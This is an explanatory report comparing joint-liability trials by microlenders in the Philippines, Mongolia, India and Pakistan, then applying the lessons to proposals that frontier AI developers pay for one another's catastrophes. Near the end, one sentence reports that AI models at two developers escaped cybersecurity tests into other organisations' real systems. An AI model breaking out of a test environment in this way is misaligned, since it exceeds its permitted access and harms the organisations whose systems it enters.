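The trials also did not include a crisis, so they don't show how Green Bank's borrowers would have behaved in one. Giné and Karlan suggest that screening and monitoring by neighbours might matter only in extreme circumstances, which were too rare during the three years to affect the averages. A woman whose business fails in an ordinary month can often borrow from relatives or draw on her savings, so she may not need her partners, but she might need them badly in a crisis that spared some members of her group.

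## What studies in Mongolia, India and Pakistan found, and why results differ

Green Bank's borrowers repaid about as well without joint liability as with it, and a randomised trial in Mongolia also found no difference in repayment between joint and individual liability. But after a lender in India and another in Pakistan replaced individual liability with joint liability, their borrowers missed fewer payments. Unlike in the two trials, neither of these lenders chose at random which borrowers would become jointly liable. But the four lenders made quite different changes, which probably explains more of the disagreement than the study designs do.

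### XacBank in Mongolia

In early 2008 XacBank, one of Mongolia's main banks, and a women's organisation signed up 1,148 women in 40 villages for a trial. Their households earned on average just over a third as much as the average rural Mongolian household. Mongolia has fewer than two people per square kilometre, and the villages were on average 116 kilometres from the provincial towns where the bank's loan officers work, so weekly repayment meetings were not feasible.

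In *Group Lending or Individual Lending?*, Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 15 villages to joint liability loans, 15 to individual loans and 10 to a control group, where XacBank would lend to none of the participating women for a year and a half. The women learned their village's assignment only after they had signed up.

In the joint liability villages, women formed their own groups and had to save a fifth of the loan before they could borrow. The group's leader collected the instalments each month and passed them to the loan officer. If a group did not repay in full, XacBank would stop lending to all its members. Of the women with individual loans, 91% pledged collateral, worth nearly 90% of the loan on average. Their first loans were larger, at $411 compared with $279 for group borrowers. Under both contracts, a woman who repaid could borrow more next time at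 a slightly lower interest rate.

Attanasio and colleagues counted a borrower as in default if she was at least 90 days late with an instalment, and found no statistically significant difference in default between individual and joint-liability loans. But they had records for only about 600 loans, so their estimate is too rough to show that repayment was the same. If a woman had a 5% chance of defaulting on an individual loan, her chance under joint liability could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 29%, based on their estimate for all loans, adjusted for differences between borrowers.

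The repayment comparison covers only women who took a loan, and those women may also have differed between the two kinds of village. Women were more likely to borrow in the joint liability villages (57%) than in the individual liability villages (50%), and those with little borrowing experience were especially likely to join a group.

The trial found clearer effects on business ownership and food consumption. In the 2011 paper, women in joint liability villages became about 10 percentage points more likely to own a business than women in villages without loans, and those with little schooling about 29 points more likely. Households in joint liability villages consumed about 17% more food. J-PAL's *Group Lending versus Individual Lending in Mongolia*, probably using figures from the published article, reports that business ownership rose by 9 points, from 39%, and food consumption by 14%.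 Individual loans had no significant overall effect on either. However, *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) found that joint liability loans did not raise household income or total working hours.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest that group members kept one another from spending the loans on things other than investment. After six months of access to loans, women in joint liability villages were 8 percentage points less likely to give money or goods to friends, and 14 points less likely to receive any from relatives. Women in individual liability villages gave and received more. If the suggestion is right, joint liability may have helped women invest, but left the relatives and friends they used to help somewhat worse off.

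The Center for Global Development's *Randomized Test of Microcredit in Mongolia* (2011) advises some caution about these results. Forty villages is a small sample to divide into three groups. The findings on transfers also depend on how long women had been able to borrow, which XacBank did not decide at random. The bank may have lent first in villages that were already better off.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from joint liability itself. By the end of the trial, women in joint liability villages had taken an average of 0.99 loans each, compared with 0.57 in individual liability villages, so they may have gained partly because more of them borrowed, and more often. VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers* reports that women with risky projects expanded them faster under joint liability, without defaulting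 more. Stiglitz expected partners to discourage risky projects, but these women seem to have used their partners as insurance.

### Saath in India

Saath, a non-governmental organisation that works in the slums of Ahmedabad, adopted joint liability in November 2007 because it was running out of people to lend to. Each individual borrower had needed two guarantors with savings at Saath, who could not borrow until the loan was paid off, so almost every member had become either a borrower or a guarantor. After the switch, Saath gave new loans only to groups of three to six people, who signed an agreement to pay one another's debts.

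Borrowers kept their individual loans until they had repaid them, so they moved to joint liability at different times. Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, used these differences in timing to compare borrowers who had already moved with those still repaying individual loans. Their sample was 276 people who borrowed under both contracts.

These borrowers missed almost 20% of their monthly payments under individual liability and 0.1% under joint liability. Some of that fall could have come from differences between people or between months. After allowing for both, Carpena and colleagues estimate that joint liability made the same borrower 11.2 percentage points less likely to miss a payment. Their summary calls this "11 percent", but a fall of 11 points from 20% removes more than half of missed payments. Borrowers also became about 20 points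 less likely to miss the monthly savings deposit that Saath required.

Carpena and colleagues checked whether borrowers improve with practice, and found that people who took a second individual loan paid no more regularly than they had on their first. They also repeated their calculation with twelve false dates for the switch, all well before the real one. Only two produced a significant effect, and both effects were much smaller. Something that improved repayment therefore happened around the time of the switch.

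It is harder to say that joint liability was the cause, because Saath also raised the interest rate from 18% to 24% a year and replaced instalments that shrank with the debt with equal ones. Average loans grew too, from about 10,000 to 18,000 rupees. Carpena and colleagues argue that higher interest and heavier instalments should have made repayment worse, so the true effect of joint liability is probably larger than their estimate. Their argument is reasonable for the interest rate, but they concede that larger loans may have made borrowers more eager to keep their access to credit, which would have improved repayment under either contract.

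The officers' work changed too. Under individual liability, they visited every borrower at home and collected from guarantors only as a last resort. Under joint liability, they usually visited only the group's leader, and if the group's payment was short, they called the members together and collected the rest from them. Saath recorded whether it received a payment on each loan, not who provided the money, so some of the improvement is probably partners covering for one another. Lenders want this from joint liability, but the borrowers may have struggled to pay almost as often as before.

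All ten officers the researchers interviewed found collection easier under joint liability. In its operations manual, Saath told them that "the concept of peer pressure must be executed properly". Carpena and colleagues think such pressure was important, but could not test this with their data.

### Akhuwat in Pakistan

Akhuwat, a Pakistani microfinance organisation, made a similar switch in February 2011 but changed much less at the same time. Its individual borrowers had each needed one guarantor, who could not borrow in the meantime, and guarantors had complained. After the switch, borrowers formed groups of three to six and guaranteed one another. Akhuwat kept its rules on loan size and length, its monthly collections and its checks on applicants. It held no group meetings, because it thought that people in cities would lose business by attending. Any member could bring the whole group's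 payment to the local office.

In *Repaying Microcredit Loans*, Mahmud (2015) studied 14 branches in Lahore, where 6,675 people had individual loans when the lender Akhuwat announced its change to joint liability. Of these, 2,029 later borrowed under joint liability, and they were then about 40% less likely to miss a payment in a given month.

Mahmud counted a payment as missed only if the borrower paid nothing that month and was behind schedule, so borrowers who had paid ahead did not count as late. When she used Saath's simpler definition instead, joint liability appeared to help more, which suggests the estimate for Saath is somewhat too high.

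First-time Akhuwat borrowers missed about 6% of their payments under individual liability and 4% under joint liability. They had no earlier Akhuwat loan to learn from, so practice cannot explain the difference. Borrowers also paid just as regularly on a second joint liability loan as on their first, so they did not become less careful once joint liability was no longer new to them.

To find out why some groups paid more regularly than others, Mahmud surveyed 755 borrowers by telephone about each of their partners. The borrowers had known 87% of their partners before forming the group, and met most of those at least once a week. Borrowers whose individual loans had many months left at the time of the announcement had longer to look for partners. They were more likely to choose people they already knew and saw weekly, and they missed fewer payments.

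This fits Ghatak's view that borrowers use what they know about each other to choose good partners, but it does not prove that friendship caused the better repayment. Mahmud mentions two other possibilities. Borrowers with more time could watch how earlier groups fared, and Akhuwat's staff were learning how to manage joint liability loans, so later groups might have done better whoever was in them. Her 2020 article of the same title treats prior social ties as a possible channel, but it covers the same 2011 switch, so it adds no new lender to the comparison.

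### How much the study designs explain

Almost 80% of the people who could have moved to joint liability at Saath, and about 70% at Akhuwat, did not take another loan. Both studies follow the same people under both contracts, which avoids comparing careful borrowers with careless ones, but a borrower's circumstances can change between loans. Potential partners might turn away a shopkeeper whose business had just started to fail, and he would then drop out of the study. The remaining borrowers would miss fewer payments partly because potential partners had excluded the riskiest people.

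This is one of the benefits of joint liability for the lender, but it means the shopkeeper loses credit. We can't tell from either study how many of the people who left had been unable to find partners. But Saath gained almost 800 new clients in the year after the switch, so joint liability did not shrink its business overall.

Randomisation would avoid this problem, but the Mongolian trial is too imprecise to contradict the findings from either switch. Green Bank's trials are much more precise. If ending joint liability had the reverse of the effect that Mahmud found, missed instalments among Green Bank's existing clients should have risen from about 7.5% to about 12.5%, but Giné and Karlan's results allow for a rise to 10.7% at most. Comparisons for new clients and new villages give similar results. Green Bank collected weekly and Akhuwat monthly, so the two measures are not identical,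 but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the lenders' results.

The economist Abhijit Banerjee has objected that missed payments are a poor measure, because borrowers eventually make most of them up. Loan officers might tolerate lateness more than partners do. Mahmud replies that Akhuwat's officers had to investigate each missed payment and contact the guarantor, so lateness cost the lender money. She also had little else to measure, since under 0.2% of Akhuwat's loans ended in default.

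At Akhuwat, joint liability mainly made borrowers more punctual, because nearly all of them repaid in the end anyway. Green Bank's existing clients also left only about 0.2% of their balances unpaid when their loans fell due. Saath's records do not show how much borrowers still owed, so it is unclear whether they repaid more or only paid on time.

### What each lender actually changed

Green Bank removed joint liability but kept its groups. Saath and Akhuwat moved individual borrowers into jointly liable groups. These borrowers gained partners and a duty to cover those partners' debts at the same time, so either could have caused the improvement. XacBank's trial didn't separate the two effects either, since its individual borrowers had no groups.

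The individual loans also differed in what the lender could fall back on.

| Lender | Security for an individual loan | How individual borrowers paid | Effect of joint liability on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bank | Borrower's own compulsory savings | Weekly, at a public meeting | No clear change |
| XacBank | Collateral on 91% of loans | Monthly, with no public meeting | No clear change, but a rough estimate |
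| Saath | Savings of the borrower and two guarantors, which it hardly ever took | Monthly, to an officer at home | Missed payments fell by about 11 points |
| Akhuwat | One guarantor, who could not borrow meanwhile | Monthly, at the lender's office | Borrowers about 0.6 times as likely to miss a payment |

Joint liability seems to have helped most where the alternative was weakest. At Saath, guarantors knew that the lender would almost certainly not take their savings, and first-time individual borrowers paid late 49% of the time. Mahmud thinks this rate is so high that it casts doubt on using Saath for comparison. Almost any new arrangement that made someone responsible for collecting might have lowered it.

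Saath's results for different borrowers support this explanation. Joint liability helped more with people who had missed many payments on their first loan. It also helped more with men, who missed 23% of payments under individual liability, compared with 16% for women.

But poor initial repayment can't explain Akhuwat's result. Its first-time individual borrowers missed only about 6% of their payments, while women in Green Bank's new villages missed nearly 10% of their instalments, so Akhuwat had less room for improvement.

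Joint liability made no detectable difference in the new villages either, so the explanation cannot be that it had already kept careless women out of Green Bank's centres.

The behaviour of lenders' staff may matter more. Green Bank paid its officers a bonus for good repayment, so they had a reason to pursue late payers under either contract. Saath paid its officers a fixed monthly sum, so they had no such reason to make an extra effort when nobody else was responsible for a loan. Under joint liability, a borrower's partners may pursue late payments, which Green Bank's officers were already doing and Saath's were not. This would also explain why joint liability helped less at Akhuwat, whose officers did pursue missed payments, than at Saath.

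Public meetings could explain the rest. At Green Bank, borrowers who missed a payment did so in front of their neighbours, whichever contract they had. At Saath and Akhuwat, an individual borrower who missed a payment might have faced only an officer and perhaps a guarantor. Joint liability gave several other people a reason to find out about the missed payment. Mahmud suggests that a lender might use it as a cheap substitute for meetings, particularly in cities.

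The Mongolian trial counts somewhat against this suggestion, because it found no clear difference between the two contracts even though XacBank held no public meetings under either. But nearly all the individual borrowers had pledged collateral, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Overall, these studies suggest that joint liability adds little where a lender has other strong ways to get its money back, and more where it has few.

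### Why groups can repay without joint liability

In a 2016 paper, De Quidt and colleagues worked out when implicit joint liability, in which borrowers choose to cover one another's instalments, can replace explicit joint liability.

The two women in the earlier example each owe 110, succeed nine times out of ten and value their future credit at 150. If one woman's business fails and the other's does well, individual liability lets the successful woman keep her own credit by paying her own 110. She will pay another 110 for her neighbour only if she would otherwise lose friendship or help worth at least that much. Under joint liability, a friendship worth 70 is enough, as before, because she would also lose her own credit if she refused.

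| What the friendship is worth | Loans repaid under individual liability | Loans repaid under joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 70 | 90% | 81% |
| Between 70 and 110 | 90% | 99% |
| More than 110 | 99% | 99% |

Joint liability improves repayment only for the pairs in the middle row. Close friends would help each other anyway, and women who hardly know each other do worse with it, because one failure leads both to default. A lender with all three kinds of pairs might find that joint liability made no difference on average, even though it helped some and harmed others.

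Individual liability is also better for close friends in a month when the successful woman can't cover both loans. Suppose she has only 150. Under joint liability she would lose her credit even if she paid her own debt, so she has no reason to pay anything. Under individual liability she still pays her own 110. This is one reason De Quidt and colleagues found that borrowers with very valuable friendships were slightly better off without explicit joint liability.

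Repayment at Green Bank worsened only among women with few ties to the rest of their centre, which fits this account. But Giné and Karlan found little direct evidence that members were helping one another to repay, so implicit joint liability is at best a partial explanation for Green Bank's results.

Before Saath and Akhuwat switched to joint liability, their borrowers may not have been able to get this help from one another. A friend could always have lent a borrower the instalment, but might not have known that a payment was late, and the lenders had not put borrowers into groups whose members all owed money on the same day. The switches could therefore have helped borrowers repay by creating groups, even if the duty to pay for one another added little.

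A trial in Kolkata offers the best evidence that groups can help repayment without joint liability. Feigenberg, Field and Pande studied new borrowers who belonged to groups but were each liable only for their own loans. They randomly assigned the groups to meet weekly or monthly during the first loan, and all groups met equally often during the second.

Borrowers who had met weekly were about a third as likely to default on the second loan as those who had met monthly. Nearly two years after the trial, they still saw each other more often and were more willing to share risks in an experimental game. Groups assigned to meet weekly but pay monthly had much the same results as those that met and paid weekly, so the improvements seem to have come from the meetings rather than the smaller, more frequent payments.

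Field and Pande reported in 2008 that meeting monthly instead of weekly saved time without increasing defaults during the first loan. The benefit of weekly meetings appeared only afterwards, once the women who had attended them knew one another better. A lender that judged the meetings by a single loan would therefore conclude that they wasted time.

This trial suggests one reason Green Bank lost so little when it dropped joint liability. The bank's clients had met every week for years, so many had probably become close enough to help each other or to care what the others thought. But the trial did not vary liability, so it cannot show whether joint liability would have added anything to weekly meetings.

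Meetings also take up borrowers' time. De Quidt and colleagues argue that a lender should require meetings only if it has reason to think borrowers would not meet on their own. Mahmud's survey suggests that many of Akhuwat's borrowers would have done so, since they were already seeing their partners every week.

### What trial would settle the question

Carpena and colleagues proposed an experiment to compare several kinds of group lending, including groups that borrowers choose, groups that the lender assigns at random, and groups without joint liability. It would separate the effect of having partners from the effect of being liable for their loans, which only Green Bank's study does among the four. But it would leave out public meetings, and those may explain why Green Bank's results differ from Akhuwat's.

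A better design would have one lender offer the same loan in five ways, with villages or neighbourhoods assigned at random:

- to people who borrow alone;
- to groups without joint liability that never have to meet;
- to groups with joint liability that never have to meet;
- to groups without joint liability that pay at a public meeting;
- to groups with joint liability that pay at a public meeting.

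If joint liability substitutes for meetings, it should improve repayment in groups that do not meet and make little difference in those that do. If having partners is what matters, groups should repay better than individual borrowers, whether or not their members are jointly liable.

The lender would have to ask for the same savings or collateral in all five, pay its officers in the same way, and record the time they spent collecting. It should note who paid each instalment, so that researchers could tell a borrower who paid on time from one whose partners had paid for her. The researchers should also track everyone who applied, including people who could not find partners. And the lender would need to enforce joint liability strictly, which Green Bank did not.

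The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed payments from 6% to 4%, the difference seen among Akhuwat's first-time borrowers, a trial using one month's payments would need about 1,900 borrowers under each contract. Neighbours often have good and bad months together, so 20 borrowers from one village provide less information than 20 from different places. If differences between villages accounted for 5% of the variation in missed payments, the trial would need nearly twice as many people, or about 180 villages of 20 borrowers for each contract and 900 for all five. Following borrowers for a year or two would reduce these numbers.

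XacBank's trial had only 30 villages with loans. Akhuwat had more than 300,000 active loans in 207 towns and cities by the end of 2014. A lender of that size could run a larger trial if it were willing to assign contracts at random.

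## The proposal to make frontier AI developers pay for one another's catastrophes

Nobody could run a trial of joint liability on AI developers, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a rule about paying for catastrophes is properly tested only when one happens. The case for joint liability therefore rests on theory and on comparisons with other industries. Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, made that case in 2025. He called his proposal "shared residual liability" because the other developers would pay only what the developer at fault could not.

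### Damages that no developer can pay

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that every AI developer is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. He thinks someone could use an AI system to sabotage infrastructure or spread a virus on an even larger scale. A developer that belongs to a very large company, as Google DeepMind does, might be able to pay for another Katrina, but no company could pay for another pandemic.

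Insurance covers little of the gap. OpenAI reportedly has roughly $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The largest specialised AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from ordinary business policies.

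Victims bear any losses that the developer and its insurers cannot pay, and this shortfall also weakens the developer's reason to prevent the disaster. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this year and would cost $100 billion, of which the developer responsible could pay $20 billion. A $200 million safety measure that halved that chance would save society $500 million on average but save the developer only $100 million, so the developer does better without it. The woman who preferred the trading venture to the hens was in the same position, since she had no land to lose.

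Friedman adds two reasons why developers spend too little on safety. First, they are racing one another, and a company that moves computing power from improving its models to making them safe may lose ground to rivals that don't. Second, regulators are slow. If they required audits only for models above a certain size, for example, developers might soon build smaller models that were just as dangerous.

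### Who would pay, and how much

Under Friedman's rule, the other developers would divide the unpaid damages according to how risky each was. A formula would estimate that risk from factors such as the computing power a developer uses, the number of parameters in its models (the adjustable values set during training) and its revenue from AI. He takes the idea from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges each bank partly according to its risk. The overall scheme follows state guaranty associations, which cover a failed insurer's policyholders with money raised from the surviving insurers.

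In the example, $80 billion would remain after the developer at fault had paid its $20 billion. Three other developers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% under the formula would owe $40 billion, $24 billion and $16 billion. The safety measure would now save the three a total of $400 million on average. If they paid half its cost, it would be worthwhile for the developer that had to adopt it, and they would still be $300 million better off.

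The developer that might cause the disaster can still lose at most $20 billion, so the rule gives it no new reason to adopt the measure, except that being safer might reduce its share of the bill for another developer's disaster. Most of the improvement has to come from its rivals, as it came from neighbours in Stiglitz's account of Grameen.

Friedman expects developers to respond in several ways. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, and he suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow this. They might jointly develop methods for detecting and constraining dangerous behaviour in AI systems. These methods are easy to copy and therefore hard to profit from, but a developer that has to pay for its rivals' failures gains when its rivals use them too. Or they might insure one another through a jointly owned company, as many of the largest American law firms do, and charge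 higher premiums to members with poor safety practices. He leaves the choice to the developers because they know more than regulators and can act faster. These responses all depend on whether rivals would monitor one another.

Friedman's argument is very close to the economists' case for joint liability, but he does not mention group lending in either this article or a shorter version, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. He draws his comparisons from insurance, banking and law firms. Microfinance therefore offers evidence about the rule beyond what he used in these versions.

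The formula's weakness is that computing power, parameters and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is, not how careful it is. Two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one spent ten times as much on safety. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that insurers may also have to price AI risk by a customer's size and line of business. He concludes that such crude prices can discourage companies from doing too much of something dangerous, but may not make them do it more carefully. A formula that included safety test results would work better, if regulators could find tests that developers couldn't game.

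The rule also cannot raise more money than the developers have. Four companies with $20 billion each could pay $80 billion, which would greatly help the victims of a $100 billion disaster but cover only 0.5% of the losses in a $16 trillion one. If one company could not afford its share, the others would have to cover it, or the victims would not get that money.

### Friedman's answer on moral hazard

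A developer that expects its rivals to pay for its failures might take more risk. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the others pay only after the developer at fault has paid all it can. State guaranty funds work this way, since they pay nothing until an insurer is insolvent. In the example, the developer would lose its $20 billion with or without the rule, so the rule would not make it less careful.

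He sees a drawback, however, because the failed developer might be the one best able to prevent further harm, perhaps because it was close to an important safety discovery. Bankruptcy could also send its staff and models to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. He therefore considers having the others pay sooner, once damages pass a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the developer can afford, or whenever a public authority decides. Another possibility is to require exhaustion with some exceptions.

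Making rivals pay sooner would bring the moral hazard back. If they took over after the first $5 billion, halving the risk would save the developer at fault only $25 million on average, instead of $100 million. Friedman would counter this by treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer had to repay over time, and by denying it government grants and certain legal protections. The loans would restore much of the incentive to reduce risk if the developer survived to repay them, but if it went bankrupt anyway, its rivals would bear the loss.

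Friedman also points out that present law creates moral hazard, because judgment-proof developers already take risks at the public's expense. Shared residual liability would move that cost to their rivals, who could put pressure on a company they thought was becoming reckless and would have more reason to do so. This is a good reply to the claim that existing law is safer, but it assumes that pressure from competitors would work.

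### Compulsory insurance and mutuals

Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance each. The policies would have to cover disasters that insurers usually exclude, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI products and might benefit from the requirement, although it did not fund the paper.

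Trout spoke to insurers and concluded that a few of them might cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, at a price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Probably none would cover much more than $500 million. He therefore thinks governments should encourage developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If developers failed to agree on one, the government could make insurance companies cover them through a joint pool, which would charge more. Trout would also forbid developers to meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because the largest developers would otherwise do this and no outsider would be checking on them.

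Trout's model is the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up an institute that inspects every plant, and later a mutual insurer that covers only the institute's members and uses its inspections in setting their premiums. He considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, though he notes that federal regulators could still revoke an operator's licence.

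Premiums alone would probably not change much. A fair price for a 1% chance of having to pay $2 billion is $20 million a year, so halving the risk would save the developer only $10 million. With the $100 million it already saves, that makes $110 million, but the safety measure costs $200 million. To change what developers do, the insurer would also have to refuse to cover careless ones or pay for safety research itself. Trout expects a mutual to do both. But he accepts that insurers will find the risk hard to price, and he found that they have suffered ruinous losses from disasters they had not imagined, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

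He is less confident about shared residual liability. He agrees that it would make developers' common interest in safety more explicit, but doubts that this would be enough to make them act on it. He compares it to a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. The amendment requires every operator to contribute after a major accident at anyone's plant if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance, but the Three Mile Island accident still happened in 1979.

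An earlier proposal, Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), is nearly the opposite of Friedman's. It would make the developer alone liable to victims, regardless of fault, but only up to a limit, to keep the risk insurable. Trout defends the limit by arguing that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. That is true, but a legal limit below the company's wealth would leave victims with less than they could collect now.

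Companies have also formed mutuals without a government mandate. British shipowners founded one in 1855, a year after a new law exposed them to large claims that ordinary insurers did not want to cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes the clubs that grew out of it. Twelve of them now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They divide any claim above $10 million among themselves, and they can raise premiums or refuse cover for members that ignore their safety rules.

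Afroze proposes similar pools for companies that sell or use AI agents in finance, health care and hiring. She would require companies above a certain size to join, because careful companies might otherwise stay out, as safe borrowers do when a bank charges everyone the same interest rate. Members would share claims of between $50 million and $500 million, and the pools would buy outside insurance for anything larger. The pools might cover claims over a faulty hiring system, but they are not designed for a $100 billion catastrophe.

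### A federal backstop

CSIS recommends a layered scheme, also based on the Price-Anderson Act. The developer at fault would pay first, then the industry, and then the federal government. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. That report suggested about $500 million for the developer and a pool in the low tens of billions for the industry.

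The pool is a limited form of shared residual liability, since developers would pay for one another's disasters up to a fixed amount. But the developer at fault might have much less to lose than under Friedman's rule. If it owed only its $500 million and a quarter of a $20 billion pool, the catastrophe would cost it $5.5 billion instead of $20 billion, and halving the risk would reduce its expected loss by less than $30 million. CSIS would use federal money only after the industry's runs out, so that companies keep a stake in preventing losses, but a rich developer's stake could be much smaller than it is now.

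CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but delay it until better records of AI incidents show which losses private insurers cannot cover. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. Without a definition, CSIS expects years of lawsuits like the one in which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

### Joint and several liability along the supply chain

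Lawyers use "joint and several liability" for a different rule. When several parties help cause the same harm, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the non-profit Future of Life Institute wrote for state legislatures, would apply this rule to frontier developers.

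The bill covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Every frontier developer in the harmful model's "chain of development" would be liable for all the damages, including any that built an earlier version, substantially modified the model, or published the files that let others run it.

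Suppose one developer publishes a model, a second modifies it, and the modified model causes the $100 billion catastrophe. Victims could claim the full amount from either company. If the second could pay only $20 billion, the first would owe the other $80 billion, however small its part in the disaster. The first developer therefore has a strong reason to care who can modify its model. A third developer with no connection to the model would owe nothing, whereas under Friedman's rule it would have to contribute.

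The boundary is not always clear. The chain includes developers whose models someone has distilled, meaning used their outputs to train a new model. A company might therefore become liable for a catastrophe caused by a rival that had distilled its model without permission, unless a court decided that the company's contribution was too remote.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another model bill, would extend joint and several liability to companies that distribute or deploy an AI model. This liability would apply only if the model is defective, and only to parties whose own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning that the conduct was closely enough connected to the harm for the law to hold them responsible.

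The table shows how each rule would divide the $100 billion if the developer at fault could pay $20 billion and the others could afford their shares. The backstop row assumes a $20 billion pool and no further liability for the developer.

| Rule | Developer at fault | Other developers | Left for victims or the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $20 billion | Nothing | $80 billion |
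| Shared residual liability, after exhaustion | $20 billion | $80 billion | Nothing |
| Trout's compulsory insurance through a mutual | $20 billion | $2 billion, from the mutual that all members fund | $78 billion |
| Layered backstop | $0.5 billion, plus its share of the pool | The rest of the $20 billion pool | $79.5 billion |
| Liability along the chain of development | $20 billion | $80 billion, but only from developers in the chain | Nothing, or $80 billion if nobody else is in the chain |

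Only Friedman's rule makes unconnected rivals liable for the whole remainder. It compensates victims best in this example, but it exposes careful developers to the largest bills for other developers' mistakes.

### Where the law stands

As of early October 2026, no jurisdiction appeared to require a frontier developer to pay damages owed by an unconnected rival. Friedman's proposal and the Future of Life Institute's bills are not law.

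In the United States, victims would mostly have to rely on tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) considers tort law inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects harmful. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate developers and reduce the risks before anything goes wrong. Friedman's rule could not fix weak tort law, because the other developers owe nothing until a court finds one developer liable. Friedman acknowledges that his rule would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

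Europe has not gone further. According to CSIS, the European Union abandoned the liability part of its AI framework, so the rules differ from one member state to another. In Britain, someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove negligence, although manufacturers are strictly liable for cars in self-driving mode. Contracts determine much of the remaining liability, and OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over 12 months.

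Recent American state laws mainly require developers to disclose information. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register starting in November.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and does not address who would pay if one of the companies caused a catastrophe.

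## What the lenders' experience implies for liability among AI developers

Friedman compares AI developers with insurers, banks and law firms. Nobody has tested whether developers would behave like jointly liable borrowers, so any lesson from Grameen or Green Bank is an inference. It holds only as far as developers resemble the neighbours in the economists' models, who know what a borrower is doing, can punish her easily, and lose money if she defaults. A law can make developers lose money when a rival fails, but it can't by itself let them see what the rival is doing or give them an easy way to punish it.

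### Five developers and a $600 billion disaster

Suppose five developers of equal size each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that does $600 billion of damage, and each can pay up to $200 billion. Under shared residual liability, the developer at fault pays its $200 billion and the other four split the remaining $400 billion, owing $100 billion each.

On average, each developer then pays $2 billion a year for its own disasters and $4 billion for its rivals'. It would pay the same $6 billion in total if it could cover all the damage from its own disasters, but under joint liability two-thirds of that amount depends on how careful other companies are.

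If one developer cuts its risk from 1% to 0.8%, these are the average savings each year:

| Who saves | Ordinary liability | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that cuts its risk | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Its four rivals | Nothing | $0.8 billion ($0.2 billion each) |
| Victims | $0.8 billion | Nothing, because the rivals would have paid them |
| Total | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

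As in the $100 billion example, all of the added incentive goes to the rivals. If the precaution costs $1 billion a year, the developer won't pay for it alone. But if its four rivals contributed $0.16 billion each, it would pay only $0.36 billion, and all five would gain. If one rival refuses, the other three must pay $0.2 billion each, which is exactly what they save, so they gain nothing by contributing. Stiglitz expected members of large lending groups to leave the monitoring to one another. Developers could have the same problem in a group of five. A mutual that charged every developer would avoid it, as long as none could stay out.

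Friedman also wants the formula that divides the bill to reward care. Suppose one developer halves its risk to 0.5% without shrinking, which saves it $1 billion a year on its own disasters. If the formula is based on computing power and revenue, the developer still owes a quarter of every rival's unpaid damages. If the formula could be based on risk itself, the developer's share would fall to a seventh, or $57 billion, saving it another $1.7 billion a year. An accurate formula would therefore reward care more than the developer's liability for its own disasters does.

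A formula based on size could even discourage care. If the formula counted only computing power, a developer that increased its computing power by 20% to run safety tests would owe $114 billion instead of $100 billion.

Paying for one disaster would also leave the survivors with only $100 billion each. They would then have less to lose from a disaster of their own, so cutting their risk to 0.8% would save them $0.2 billion a year instead of $0.4 billion.

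Joint liability protects nobody when a disease kills all the hens in a village, and AI developers may be exposed to the same kind of shared bad luck. In 2026, models at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of cybersecurity tests and into the real systems of other organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If one flaw caused disasters at several of the five developers at once, victims would receive the following amounts:

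| Developers that fail together | Damage | Paid under ordinary liability | Paid under shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $600 billion | $200 billion | $600 billion |
| Two | $1,200 billion | $400 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Three | $1,800 billion | $600 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Five | $3,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |

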